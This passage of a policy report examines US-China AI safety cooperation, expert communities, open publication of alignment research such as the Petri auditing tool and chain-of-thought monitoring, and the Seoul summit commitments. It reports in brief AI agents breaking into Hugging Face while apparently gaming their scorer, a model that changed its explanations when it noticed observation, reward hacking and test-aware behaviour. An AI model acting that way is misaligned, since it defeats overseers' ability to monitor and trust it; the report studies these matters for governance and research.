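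American companies have since made contact harder. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Accusations of copying have added to the difficulty. On September 8, 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. An American security team that found a new jailbreak would struggle to justify to its own government sharing the details with one of those six firms.

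In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and to report on their meetings if they went. This is partway to state control as defined at the start, because the government discourages outside contact without owning the companies. The instruction also supports Chan's argument at Brookings that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top."

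Open models make up for a little of the missing contact, mostly for the American side. American testers can examine an open Chinese model without the developer's help, as CAISSI did with Kimi K3. Chinese institutes cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights private and restrict access from China. Neither side can learn from a downloaded model about incidents that happened during its training.

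The companies have so little contact that an official channel would add to it rather than replace it, and even a slow channel would be better than nothing. But the governments have not yet brought in the developers, who are needed to make it work. Harjani told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing from the plan, and only the developers could explain what an agent had done and why. A working channel would need to let an engineer at OpenAI answer questions from a counterpart in Beijing, at least with an official from each government on the call.

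State control of AI developers would do less harm to contact between the United States and China than to contact between American developers, because the two countries' developers have so little contact to lose. It could even remove one obstacle, because a government that ran a frontier developer could learn of an incident without first passing a reporting law. But if that developer's agent broke into a system, the break-in would be an act of a state laboratory, and the victim would have even more reason to doubt that it was an accident.

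## Scientists and experts who advise several governments

American and Chinese developers have almost no direct contact on safety, but in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei were listed as contributors to the same report on AI safety research. They took part as experts, alongside academics and staff of government institutes. Groups like this can't give companies orders or commit governments to treaties, but political scientists have found cases in which experts changed what governments wanted, and have developed a theory of how this happens.

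### What makes an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a collection of case studies, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

- They share values that give them a reason to act, such as a belief that coastal countries ought to protect the sea between them.
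- They share causal beliefs about how a problem arises, and therefore about which policies would reduce it.
- They share standards of evidence, so they can agree on which findings to trust.
- They share a policy aim, and apply their skills to it because they think people will be better off as a result.

A profession usually lacks some of these. Economists have a common training but disagree about what governments should do, so they are not an epistemic community, although a school such as the Keynesians could be one. An interest group has a policy aim but no agreed causal theory. Haas proposes a demanding test to tell experts from lobbyists. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the whaling debate, he counts the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, and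 both the whaling industry and the environmental campaigners as interest groups.

### How experts change what a government wants

The process starts with uncertainty, because a government may not know what will happen if it acts, or its success may depend on what other governments do. Politicians can often tolerate this uncertainty for years, until they see in a crisis that their usual procedures don't work. They may then not even know which policy would serve their own political interests, because they can't tell who would gain or lose from each one.

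In a crisis, governments want advice. The experts they consult can explain what caused the crisis, rule out some options and propose others. A minister still makes the decision, but chooses from options the experts have helped select.

Advice has a more lasting effect if the experts enter government. Those with posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats can influence routine decisions long after the crisis has passed. If members of the same expert community hold such posts in several countries, each government hears a similar account of the problem and may adopt similar policies. Cooperation is then easier because the governments already want roughly the same thing.

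### Pollution in the Mediterranean

In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean adopted a joint plan against pollution under the United Nations Environment Programme. The countries included Israel and several Arab states, and Greece and Turkey, which had come close to war over Cyprus the year before. Their first two protocols, in 1976, covered dumping from ships and aircraft and oil emergencies. A later one covered pollution from land, which was politically harder because it meant regulating each country's own factories, farms and sewers.

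Some of the poorer countries had suspected that pollution control was a luxury for the rich, or a way to slow their industrial growth. The UN program helped reduce this suspicion by giving their laboratories equipment and training to monitor the sea. Their governments could then get evidence from their own scientists instead of having to trust French ones.

Haas's *Do regimes matter?* (1989) concludes that the plan empowered a group of experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. The experts worked as a coalition across borders, and the countries' policies converged. The agreement gave scientists money and positions, which they used to change what their governments wanted, whereas governments usually decide what they want before signing an agreement.

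The plan is good evidence that technical cooperation can survive between hostile governments, but weaker evidence that the scientists caused the later policies, because tourism also gave coastal governments a reason to clean their beaches. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treat the plan's creation and its later operation as separate questions. This seems wise, since scientists may persuade a minister to sign a protocol and then have little say over the budget for sewage plants. Some critics add that officials chose measures their institutions could manage, without checking whether these were enough to protect the sea.

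### A theory about missile defense

Unlike marine scientists, who could measure pollution, the experts who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s had no nuclear war between two armed powers to study. In the same collection as Haas's introduction, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* argues that leaders' expectations therefore depended on the experts' causal theories and abstract models. It credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared idea of nuclear arms control.

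The community also concluded that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. A defense that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless against a full attack, but it could stop the 100 missiles the victim has left. The side with the defense might therefore be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to be safe.

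The American government adopted this reasoning as a basis for negotiation. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin struggled to see why protecting one's own people should be dangerous. Soviet and American scientists also discussed arms control at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings that began in 1957. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defenses and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

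The historian James Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for stability can't account for the course of the negotiations, and that the superpowers also used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance. For example, both wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere made it harder for countries without such weapons to develop them. McNamara told the Senate that the ban could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still allowed.

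Cameron also points out that the two sides did not restrict some improvements to their missiles. After 1972 they continued to make them more accurate and fit them with more warheads, which in theory made a disarming first strike more feasible. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, complained in 1985 that it had "gone off the tracks." Washington kept improving its arsenal partly to reassure allies who depended on American protection.

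The two accounts can be reconciled. Power and alliances explain why the superpowers wanted an agreement and why they refused to limit some weapons. They are much worse at explaining why two governments would promise not to defend their own cities, which makes little sense without the experts' theory. If this is right, experts can shape the terms of a deal that leaders already want, but they probably can't make leaders want one.

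### Convenient experts and powerful states

Critics of the theory suspect that politicians pick experts who agree with them. Haas concedes much of this, noting that leaders may seek advice to legitimize a policy they have already chosen, to justify waiting, or to have someone to blame if the policy fails. But he replies that experts appointed for political reasons may still move policy in a direction the government did not intend, and may keep their authority after the crisis ends. His argument shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

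A more basic objection is that powerful states get what they want, with or without advice. Haas again accepts part of it. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. He claims only that governments have some freedom within the limits that power sets, and that experts can influence how they use it. In a later article, *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, he adds that international rules can themselves shift power and bring in new groups with their own beliefs. The Mediterranean plan, for example, strengthened environmental scientists within their own governments.

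Agreement among experts doesn't always lead to cooperation either. When governments tried to coordinate the trade in commodities, new research showed that not all of them would gain, and the effort collapsed. States have also reacted differently to the same scientific evidence.

It is hard to say how common the successes are. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Researchers looking for influential experts will tend to study treaties that governments signed and overlook expert reports that governments ignored. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer's reassessment of the Mediterranean case reports that scholars now apply the concept of epistemic communities to many subjects besides the environment. This shows that scholars find the concept useful, but not that it can predict when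 experts will succeed.

The theory also doesn't assume that the experts are right. Haas describes knowledge as accepted belief, correct or not, and says he is concerned with the experts' influence. A confident community of experts could therefore lead several governments into the same mistake.

### Do AI safety researchers qualify?

Almost all AI safety researchers want to prevent large-scale harm and keep people in control of AI systems. But some think this requires halting the development of more capable models, while others work for the companies developing them.

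Scientists and experts who advise several governments agree on some AI safety problems but not others. Few would dispute that users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, or that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. They disagree much more about the risk that humans will lose control of advanced AI. According to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

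Standards of evidence in AI safety are still developing. The joint testing exercises showed that competent teams can get different scores from the same model, and nobody knows how well behavior in a simulation predicts behavior elsewhere. A researcher who doubts that a model would really deceive its developer has no check as simple as an oceanographer's option of taking another sample.

Researchers broadly agree that governments and companies should fund more safety research and give outsiders more access to models. They disagree on licensing, liability and whether to slow AI development.

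AI safety researchers as a whole therefore look more like a young profession than an epistemic community. A smaller group of them, including Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Stuart Russell in the United States and Andrew Yao in China, comes much closer to the definition. Its members have worked together for several years and agree that losing control of AI is a danger and that governments need to act.

### Four expert bodies

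The same people often appear in the four international bodies that advise governments on AI. One is the group that wrote the latest edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), the research agenda to which the OpenAI and Alibaba employees contributed. The other three are the writers of the International AI Safety Report, the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

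| Body | Who takes part | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts under Bengio, with an advisory panel whose members some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated | A review of the evidence, without policy recommendations |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Research priorities and, since 2026, principles for managing AI agents |
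| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior scientists, mostly from China and Western countries | Short joint statements, including proposed limits on AI |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | An annual report that informs policy without prescribing it |

#### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is useful to officials partly because it shows which claims are in dispute. Its effects on policy are hard to trace because it does not recommend any policies.

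The report's chair, Bengio, had his best-documented influence through the EU's Code of Practice. He was one of the chairs who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which now sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. This fits the theory fairly well, because an expert gained a formal role in writing rules and developers signed up to them. However, it shows the value of experts entering government more than the value of the report.

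#### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organized in May 2026, a year after the first one. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei and every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Amazon. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, sits on the steering committee with several prominent Chinese scientists. In September, US agencies accused Alibaba of copying American models, so the Consensus is one of the few safety documents that both Alibaba's and OpenAI's staff still work on.

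Scientists and experts who advise several governments work together without exchanging secrets. Bengio and colleagues describe safety research as often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property." Within that limit, the agenda calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring that someone can interrupt it. Some of the principles are less mature than others, and those for groups of agents working together still need a lot of research.

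Bengio and colleagues also admit that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They want stronger incentives and accountability to get developers to use these methods. This significantly limits what an agreed research agenda can do. On AI-generated child abuse images, for instance, they judge the science comparatively mature and see standardization and adoption as the main obstacles. For a government that wants fewer of these images, making companies act is more important than reaching another consensus.

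#### The Dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone further than the other bodies in proposing limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Two months later, ministers in Seoul named replication without explicit human approval as a severe risk. The similar wording suggests that the scientists had some influence, but officials could have taken the idea from other researchers. China did not sign the Seoul statement, even though Chinese scientists had helped write the Beijing one.

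#### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and restricted its work to non-military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has a wider mandate from governments than any of the other bodies, and gives countries without frontier developers a better chance to be heard. But the United States, where most of those developers are based, opposed the panel from the start, so it is unlikely to influence them. It is also too new to have much of a record.

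Agreement among these three bodies is weaker evidence than it appears, because their membership overlaps and their similar documents may partly reflect the views of the same people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the steering committee in Singapore and has helped convene the Dialogues. Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University also sit on the Singapore committee and have helped convene the Dialogues.

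However, the expert meetings continued when official contact did not. The US and Chinese governments reached no new agreement on AI between their leaders' statement in Lima in November 2024 and the Beijing summit of May 2026, but experts from both countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and in Shanghai that July. This is good evidence that the meetings are resilient, though the experts had less at stake than officials and less to reveal.

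### Who has the data

Experts who advise governments on AI depend on developers for data much more than the scientists in the earlier cases depended on industry. British researchers in Antarctica discovered the ozone hole in 1985 with their own instruments, and didn't need permission from the companies that made the chemicals that caused it. But the best evidence about a frontier model is often held by the company that trained it. Even the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work from records that OpenAI gave them.

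Models with public weights are a partial exception. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Independent scientists can therefore study roughly what the leading companies had some months ago, which is enough for many general questions about safeguards and deception, but not for finding out what an unreleased model did last week. Bengio and colleagues want independent third parties to have secure access, which would reduce the problem if companies or governments provided it.

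Developers' employees can supply some of what is missing, but they have a conflict of interest. The ozone case is somewhat reassuring, because Haas reports that a company's atmospheric scientists kept to their scientific beliefs even when these went against its immediate economic needs. But other scientists could also measure the atmosphere, so the company's scientists would have been caught if they had distorted the evidence. A safety researcher who plays down a finding about an unreleased model is much less likely to be caught.

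Under state control, the government would be another employer with secrets to protect. Although Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend meetings abroad, ideas about arms control still reached Moscow. General theories about AI safety would probably cross borders too, but data about a particular model probably would not, because the government would regard it as a state secret.

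### Could official talks manage without them?

A first warning about an AI incident needs little detail, so American and Chinese officials could send one without agreeing on why agents disobey. Deciding which incidents deserve a warning is harder without experts. An official with no technical help may not know whether an agent reaching the internet for ten minutes is a trivial fault or an early sign of something worse. Experts who have already worked together on how to judge such incidents, and on how to show that an attack was an accident, could save officials a lot of time, as the Brookings and Tsinghua meetings reportedly did before the Geneva talks.

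The theory suggests that such experts need positions in both governments, and their position currently looks weaker in Washington. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and a research academy under China's industry ministry, but none is listed with a US government affiliation. The many American researchers who took part came from universities, companies and non-profits. If the American officials who run the dialogue with China want advice that Chinese scientists have helped to shape, they will have to look outside their own agencies.

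## Publishing alignment research openly

Researchers in rival countries can learn from each other by reading each other's papers, without having to meet. A developer can publish an alignment method without any agreement with its users. Competitors, including the Chinese companies that would struggle to join the Frontier Model Forum, can read it on the same day as foreign governments, and anyone with the skills can check whether it works. Companies, government institutes and universities all publish, so none of them controls this channel.

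A paper explains a method, but readers must rebuild the experiment themselves. Published software lets them run it directly, and a shared dataset lets two teams compare results on the same questions.

### How one auditing tool spread

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that automates a kind of test researchers used to do by hand. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing a situation to explore, such as a model discovering wrongdoing that it could report. An AI model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario, talks to the tested model over many turns, and simulates the tools that model can use. A judge model then scores the transcript.

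The UK government was involved in Petri from the start, because Anthropic built the tool on Inspect, which UK AISI had published. Anthropic adapted its auditing agents for its 2025 exchange of tests with OpenAI, and UK AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic in IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with changes meant to make it harder for a model to recognize a test.

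Researchers with no agreement with Anthropic have also adapted Petri. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 101 of its 173 seeds but only 8 of its 38 scoring dimensions, since some of the others measure traits such as humor. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering a chatbot's training data, with OpenAI models as auditor, judge and target. It ran 1,500 audits for each filtering method, but these covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores for the same failure tended to be correlated. The audits therefore provided much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would have, and the study claimed no advantage over leaving the data unfiltered.

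Outsiders have also checked Petri itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that Petri's score for generally "concerning" behavior separated the models under comparison almost perfectly and became stable after about ten repeated runs. Some other dimensions failed the same checks. Petri's developers had themselves reported that its absolute scores are unstable, although comparisons between models are still informative. A government could therefore learn from public documents that setting a legal threshold at a particular Petri score would be a mistake.

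Neither OpenAI's own safety staff nor any Chinese group is known to have used Petri, though they may have, since anyone can download it without telling Anthropic. The case is good evidence that a method can spread quickly from a company to a government and to independent researchers, but weak evidence that rivals adopt it.

### Papers that rivals write together

Employees of different AI developers sometimes publish together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and UK AISI. The paper argues that developers can catch some misbehavior by having an automated system read a model's written reasoning, but that they could easily lose this ability.

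The argument starts from the design of today's leading models, which can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row before writing the next token. To work through a longer chain of steps, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. So on hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and at present people can usually understand it. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but they don't need to, and training could remove this tendency.

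Korbak and colleagues describe several ways to lose readable reasoning:

- More reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, may let the text drift away from ordinary English.
- If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the text may stop reflecting how the model reached its decision.
- New designs may let models reason in internal numbers that nobody can read.

Any of these could also make a model cheaper or more capable, so a company that avoids them may fall behind competitors that don't. The paper recommends that developers measure how easily they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding what to train or release. It represents the individual authors' views and does not commit their employers to anything.

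A follow-up, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), made the first request easier to meet. It includes a prompt that anyone can use to have a capable language model grade how legible another model's chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an unfavorable result of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Astra had begun to notice when it was being observed and to change its explanations accordingly. It still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, as one would expect from the 2025 argument. OpenAI released the model anyway, and it might have disclosed the result without the joint paper. But the disclosure gave other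 developers early notice that a safety method they probably also rely on was becoming less effective.

Researchers at rival AI companies have continued to write papers together. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper. Co-authors Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that developers had often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

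### How much gets published

Counts of safety papers vary a lot with the definition of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, it classed 1,178 of them, about an eighth, as safety and reliability research, a broad category. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked more narrowly at safe AI development and found 80 papers from three leading developers. Neither figure measures how much safety work the companies did, because both leave out unpublished work.

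Chinese researchers also publish a lot. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier model safety over the previous six months, a substantial share of them from 11 groups. That count is old, but the work has continued. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* lists research on safer protein models and on the risk that agents will copy themselves. In October 2026, the newsletter covered how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to fool their scorer in a similar way, so OpenAI has a reason to read DeepSeek's work.

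What developers withhold is harder to establish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, gathers statements from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, who had left OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said the company publishes most of its research on existential risks. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech and prompt injection. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk.

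The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less safe than competitors' models. Anthropic staff said their policy is to publish safety research even at some commercial cost, though teams weigh the benefit of a paper against the effort of writing it.

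These accounts come from a few people, and the essay attributes most of the unpublished work to ordinary causes such as lack of time. They show that some safety research stays private, but not how much of it would have helped anyone else.

Companies have also tried to control what outsiders publish about them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over their embedded evaluators' reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Anthropic's terms for METR turned out to be looser, but Anthropic kept the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company.

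### Warnings, secrets and know-how

Publication is a poor way to send an urgent warning because it is slow and reaches attackers at the same time as defenders. OpenAI's full report on the Hugging Face attack came out about six weeks after the break-in, which was reasonable for a technical study but too late for a victim that needed to replace its passwords.

Outsiders learn even less about failures in unreleased models. Brinton uses a METR chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* to show that between February and September 2026, Anthropic's staff generally had access to more capable models than its customers did. Researchers outside the company can't replicate a result on a model they can't use. In November, the public learned of fears about such models from the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than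 two dozen sources. Their warnings may be correct, but without a published test, other developers can't tell which fault to look for in their own systems.

Published research also often leaves out tacit knowledge. Researchers rarely write up small improvements to a training process or a monitoring system, because journals and colleagues don't regard them as new. The paper on monitoring written reasoning explains why such monitoring is useful, but not how an experienced team decides which of a thousand alarms to investigate. The OpenAI staff who overruled an alarm in June 2026 might have needed that knowledge. A former OpenAI employee says in the essay on closed-door research that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally," which may help companies in San Francisco but does little for a team in Beijing.

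### The argument for withholding some of it

Some safety findings also make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique and then helped make chatbots profitable. Research into how models work internally could similarly show a developer how to build a more powerful one. A company that publishes such a finding to improve safety may also speed up the race to build more capable AI.

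Publication can also help people misuse a model. Computer security researchers often publish flaws so that software makers will fix them, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI. One reason to agree is that a software company can usually send its customers a fix, while nobody can fix every downloaded copy of a model.

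Future models trained on many papers that describe AI systems deceiving testers may become more likely to deceive testers themselves. Developers could filter such papers out of the training data, which seems a better first step than asking researchers not to write them.

The main argument against withholding safety research is that secrecy can also cause harm. A competitor may release a model that a withheld method would have made safer, and several teams may spend months on a problem that one of them has already solved. A company's claim that a finding is too dangerous to share is also suspect if the company keeps using it to improve its own products. Companies have a selfish reason to share safety methods too, because a rival's safety failure may lose them customers. If a customer's chatbot blackmails someone, the customer may give up on chatbots altogether instead of switching to another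 company's, as they might if it had only failed to solve a problem.

There is a strong case for withholding a working jailbreak or details that would help someone build a weapon. The case is much weaker for methods of training or monitoring a model, where the risk is mostly that rivals will benefit.

### Export controls and the government reviewer

American law currently favors publication over private sharing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts technology and software from export controls if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. If a company decides to keep a result private,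 export controls can apply to that result. Anthropic could therefore post an alignment method online, where Alibaba could read it, but might need a license to email an unpublished version of it to Alibaba's safety team.

China is drawing a similar line. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers of the largest or best models would need licenses to export weights, source code and private training methods. A model could qualify by ranking among the world's top ten on any one of several measures, including safety, so in principle a company could need a license because its model was unusually safe.

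The draft exempts research and open models that are already public, but it is less clear about the act of publishing them. A registration requirement already applies, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to releasing a model openly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses. Concordia AI doesn't expect the rules to end the release of open models. Comments on the draft were due on November 15.

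If the US government took control of a frontier developer, the exemption for fundamental research could survive. It already covers scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centers, whose employers review papers before publication. Even research under specific national security controls can qualify once the researchers have met all the conditions and are free to publish. The obstacle would be getting permission to publish, because the reviewer could delay a paper, remove its most useful part or reject it. If officials classified the work, the exemption would not help.

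A government reviewer would probably approve a general theory of why models deceive, or a tool like Petri. The reviewer would be far less likely to approve a paper showing that the government's newest model had escaped its controls, since it would reveal a weakness and embarrass the government. The US testing center has stopped publishing its reports on particular models, which is a small sign that such findings could be withheld. Employees who now speak to journalists could also be prosecuted if the information were classified. University researchers could still study open models, and researchers in California could still read DeepSeek's papers as long as Beijing allowed their release.

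### What an official exchange would have to offer

In *Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes going further than publication, through a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and open all of their research to each other. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see anything one AI researcher could see, including training code, and anyone could repeat any experiment. This would expose the unreleased models and failed tests that papers leave out. It would also give each side the other's methods for building more capable systems, so it would be safe only if the joint regulation worked. The two governments haven't yet defined an AI incident, so they are a long way from such a deal.

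Publication reaches more people than any more limited exchange could. A meeting between American and Chinese officials informs only the attendees and the people they choose to tell, while a student in Nairobi can download Petri. Published work also survives a diplomatic crisis better than any meeting, because a government that stops talking to its rival can still read the rival's papers. The official work that has spread most widely in this field, including Inspect and the Network's guide to automated testing, did so because governments published it.

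Governments could do more to improve open publication than to replace it. They could pay for replications, which earn researchers little credit, and require developers to publish the results of certain safety tests. Private exchanges between governments would then be most useful for findings too dangerous to publish, such as test results that show how to build a weapon.

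## Summits and the promises made at them

Publishing a safety method doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Since 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, where they and the leading developers could make public promises. The most specific promises about severe risks came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published the safety framework they promised.

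### The four summits

| Summit | Main government text | Who stayed out | Company promises | New bodies and projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Four developers would allow tests before release | The British and American institutes; the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; ministerial statement by 27 and the EU | China | 16 companies, later 20, would publish safety frameworks | Groundwork for the Network |
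| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries, including China | The United States and the United Kingdom | No new joint promise on severe risks; the Seoul frameworks were due | Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by about 90 countries and organizations | Neither the United States nor China | Publish data on how people use AI; test models in more languages | A voluntary collection of safety tools, among others |

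Governments came closest to a specific safety promise of their own in Seoul. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that ministers set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

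China signed at Bletchley, refused in Seoul and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. The United States signed in Seoul, refused in Paris and endorsed the New Delhi text. The summit series is fairly resilient in that a major power can refuse one text and sign or endorse the next, but this is easy partly because the texts require so little of signatories.

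According to Vikaspedia's summary, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, the declaration's security section recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and best practices. Elsewhere, the endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary projects. Most of the declaration concerns access to AI, skills and economic growth, which are reasonable priorities for countries that have no frontier developer and struggle to afford computing power.

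In New Delhi, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies made their own promises to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages. The second promise is relevant to safety because the Network's testers had found somewhat weaker results outside English. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute still objected that child safety, national security and loss of control came up in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

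### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024. The 16 original signatories included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, along with xAI, France's Mistral, two organizations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined by February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, but DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

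In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. "In the extreme," it would not develop or deploy a model at all. It would publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit.

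A company might, for example, set its threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company would need safeguards strong enough to bring the risk below the threshold, or it would have to stop.

In this example, the company chooses the threshold and the test, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments may contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate." The two host governments therefore convened the summit and outlined the promise, but left the companies to decide what it would mean in practice. A company could technically comply by setting a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it.

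The signatories also promised to share details too sensitive for publication with "trusted actors," including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Zhipu would therefore report to Beijing and OpenAI to Washington. A company could fully keep this promise without telling a foreign government anything it had not published, and neither government has to pass what it learns on to the other.

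### How well they kept the promises

METR, an evaluator, listed twelve published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by late 2025. Six signatories had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honor the commitment, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are counted as failures. All three Chinese signatories failed, compared with five of the other 17, but three companies are too few to say much about Chinese developers in general.

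The summit deserves credit for some of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when they signed, so at most nine can be due to the commitments. Over half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline was in February that year, so the timing is consistent with a public promise pushing the slower companies to act.

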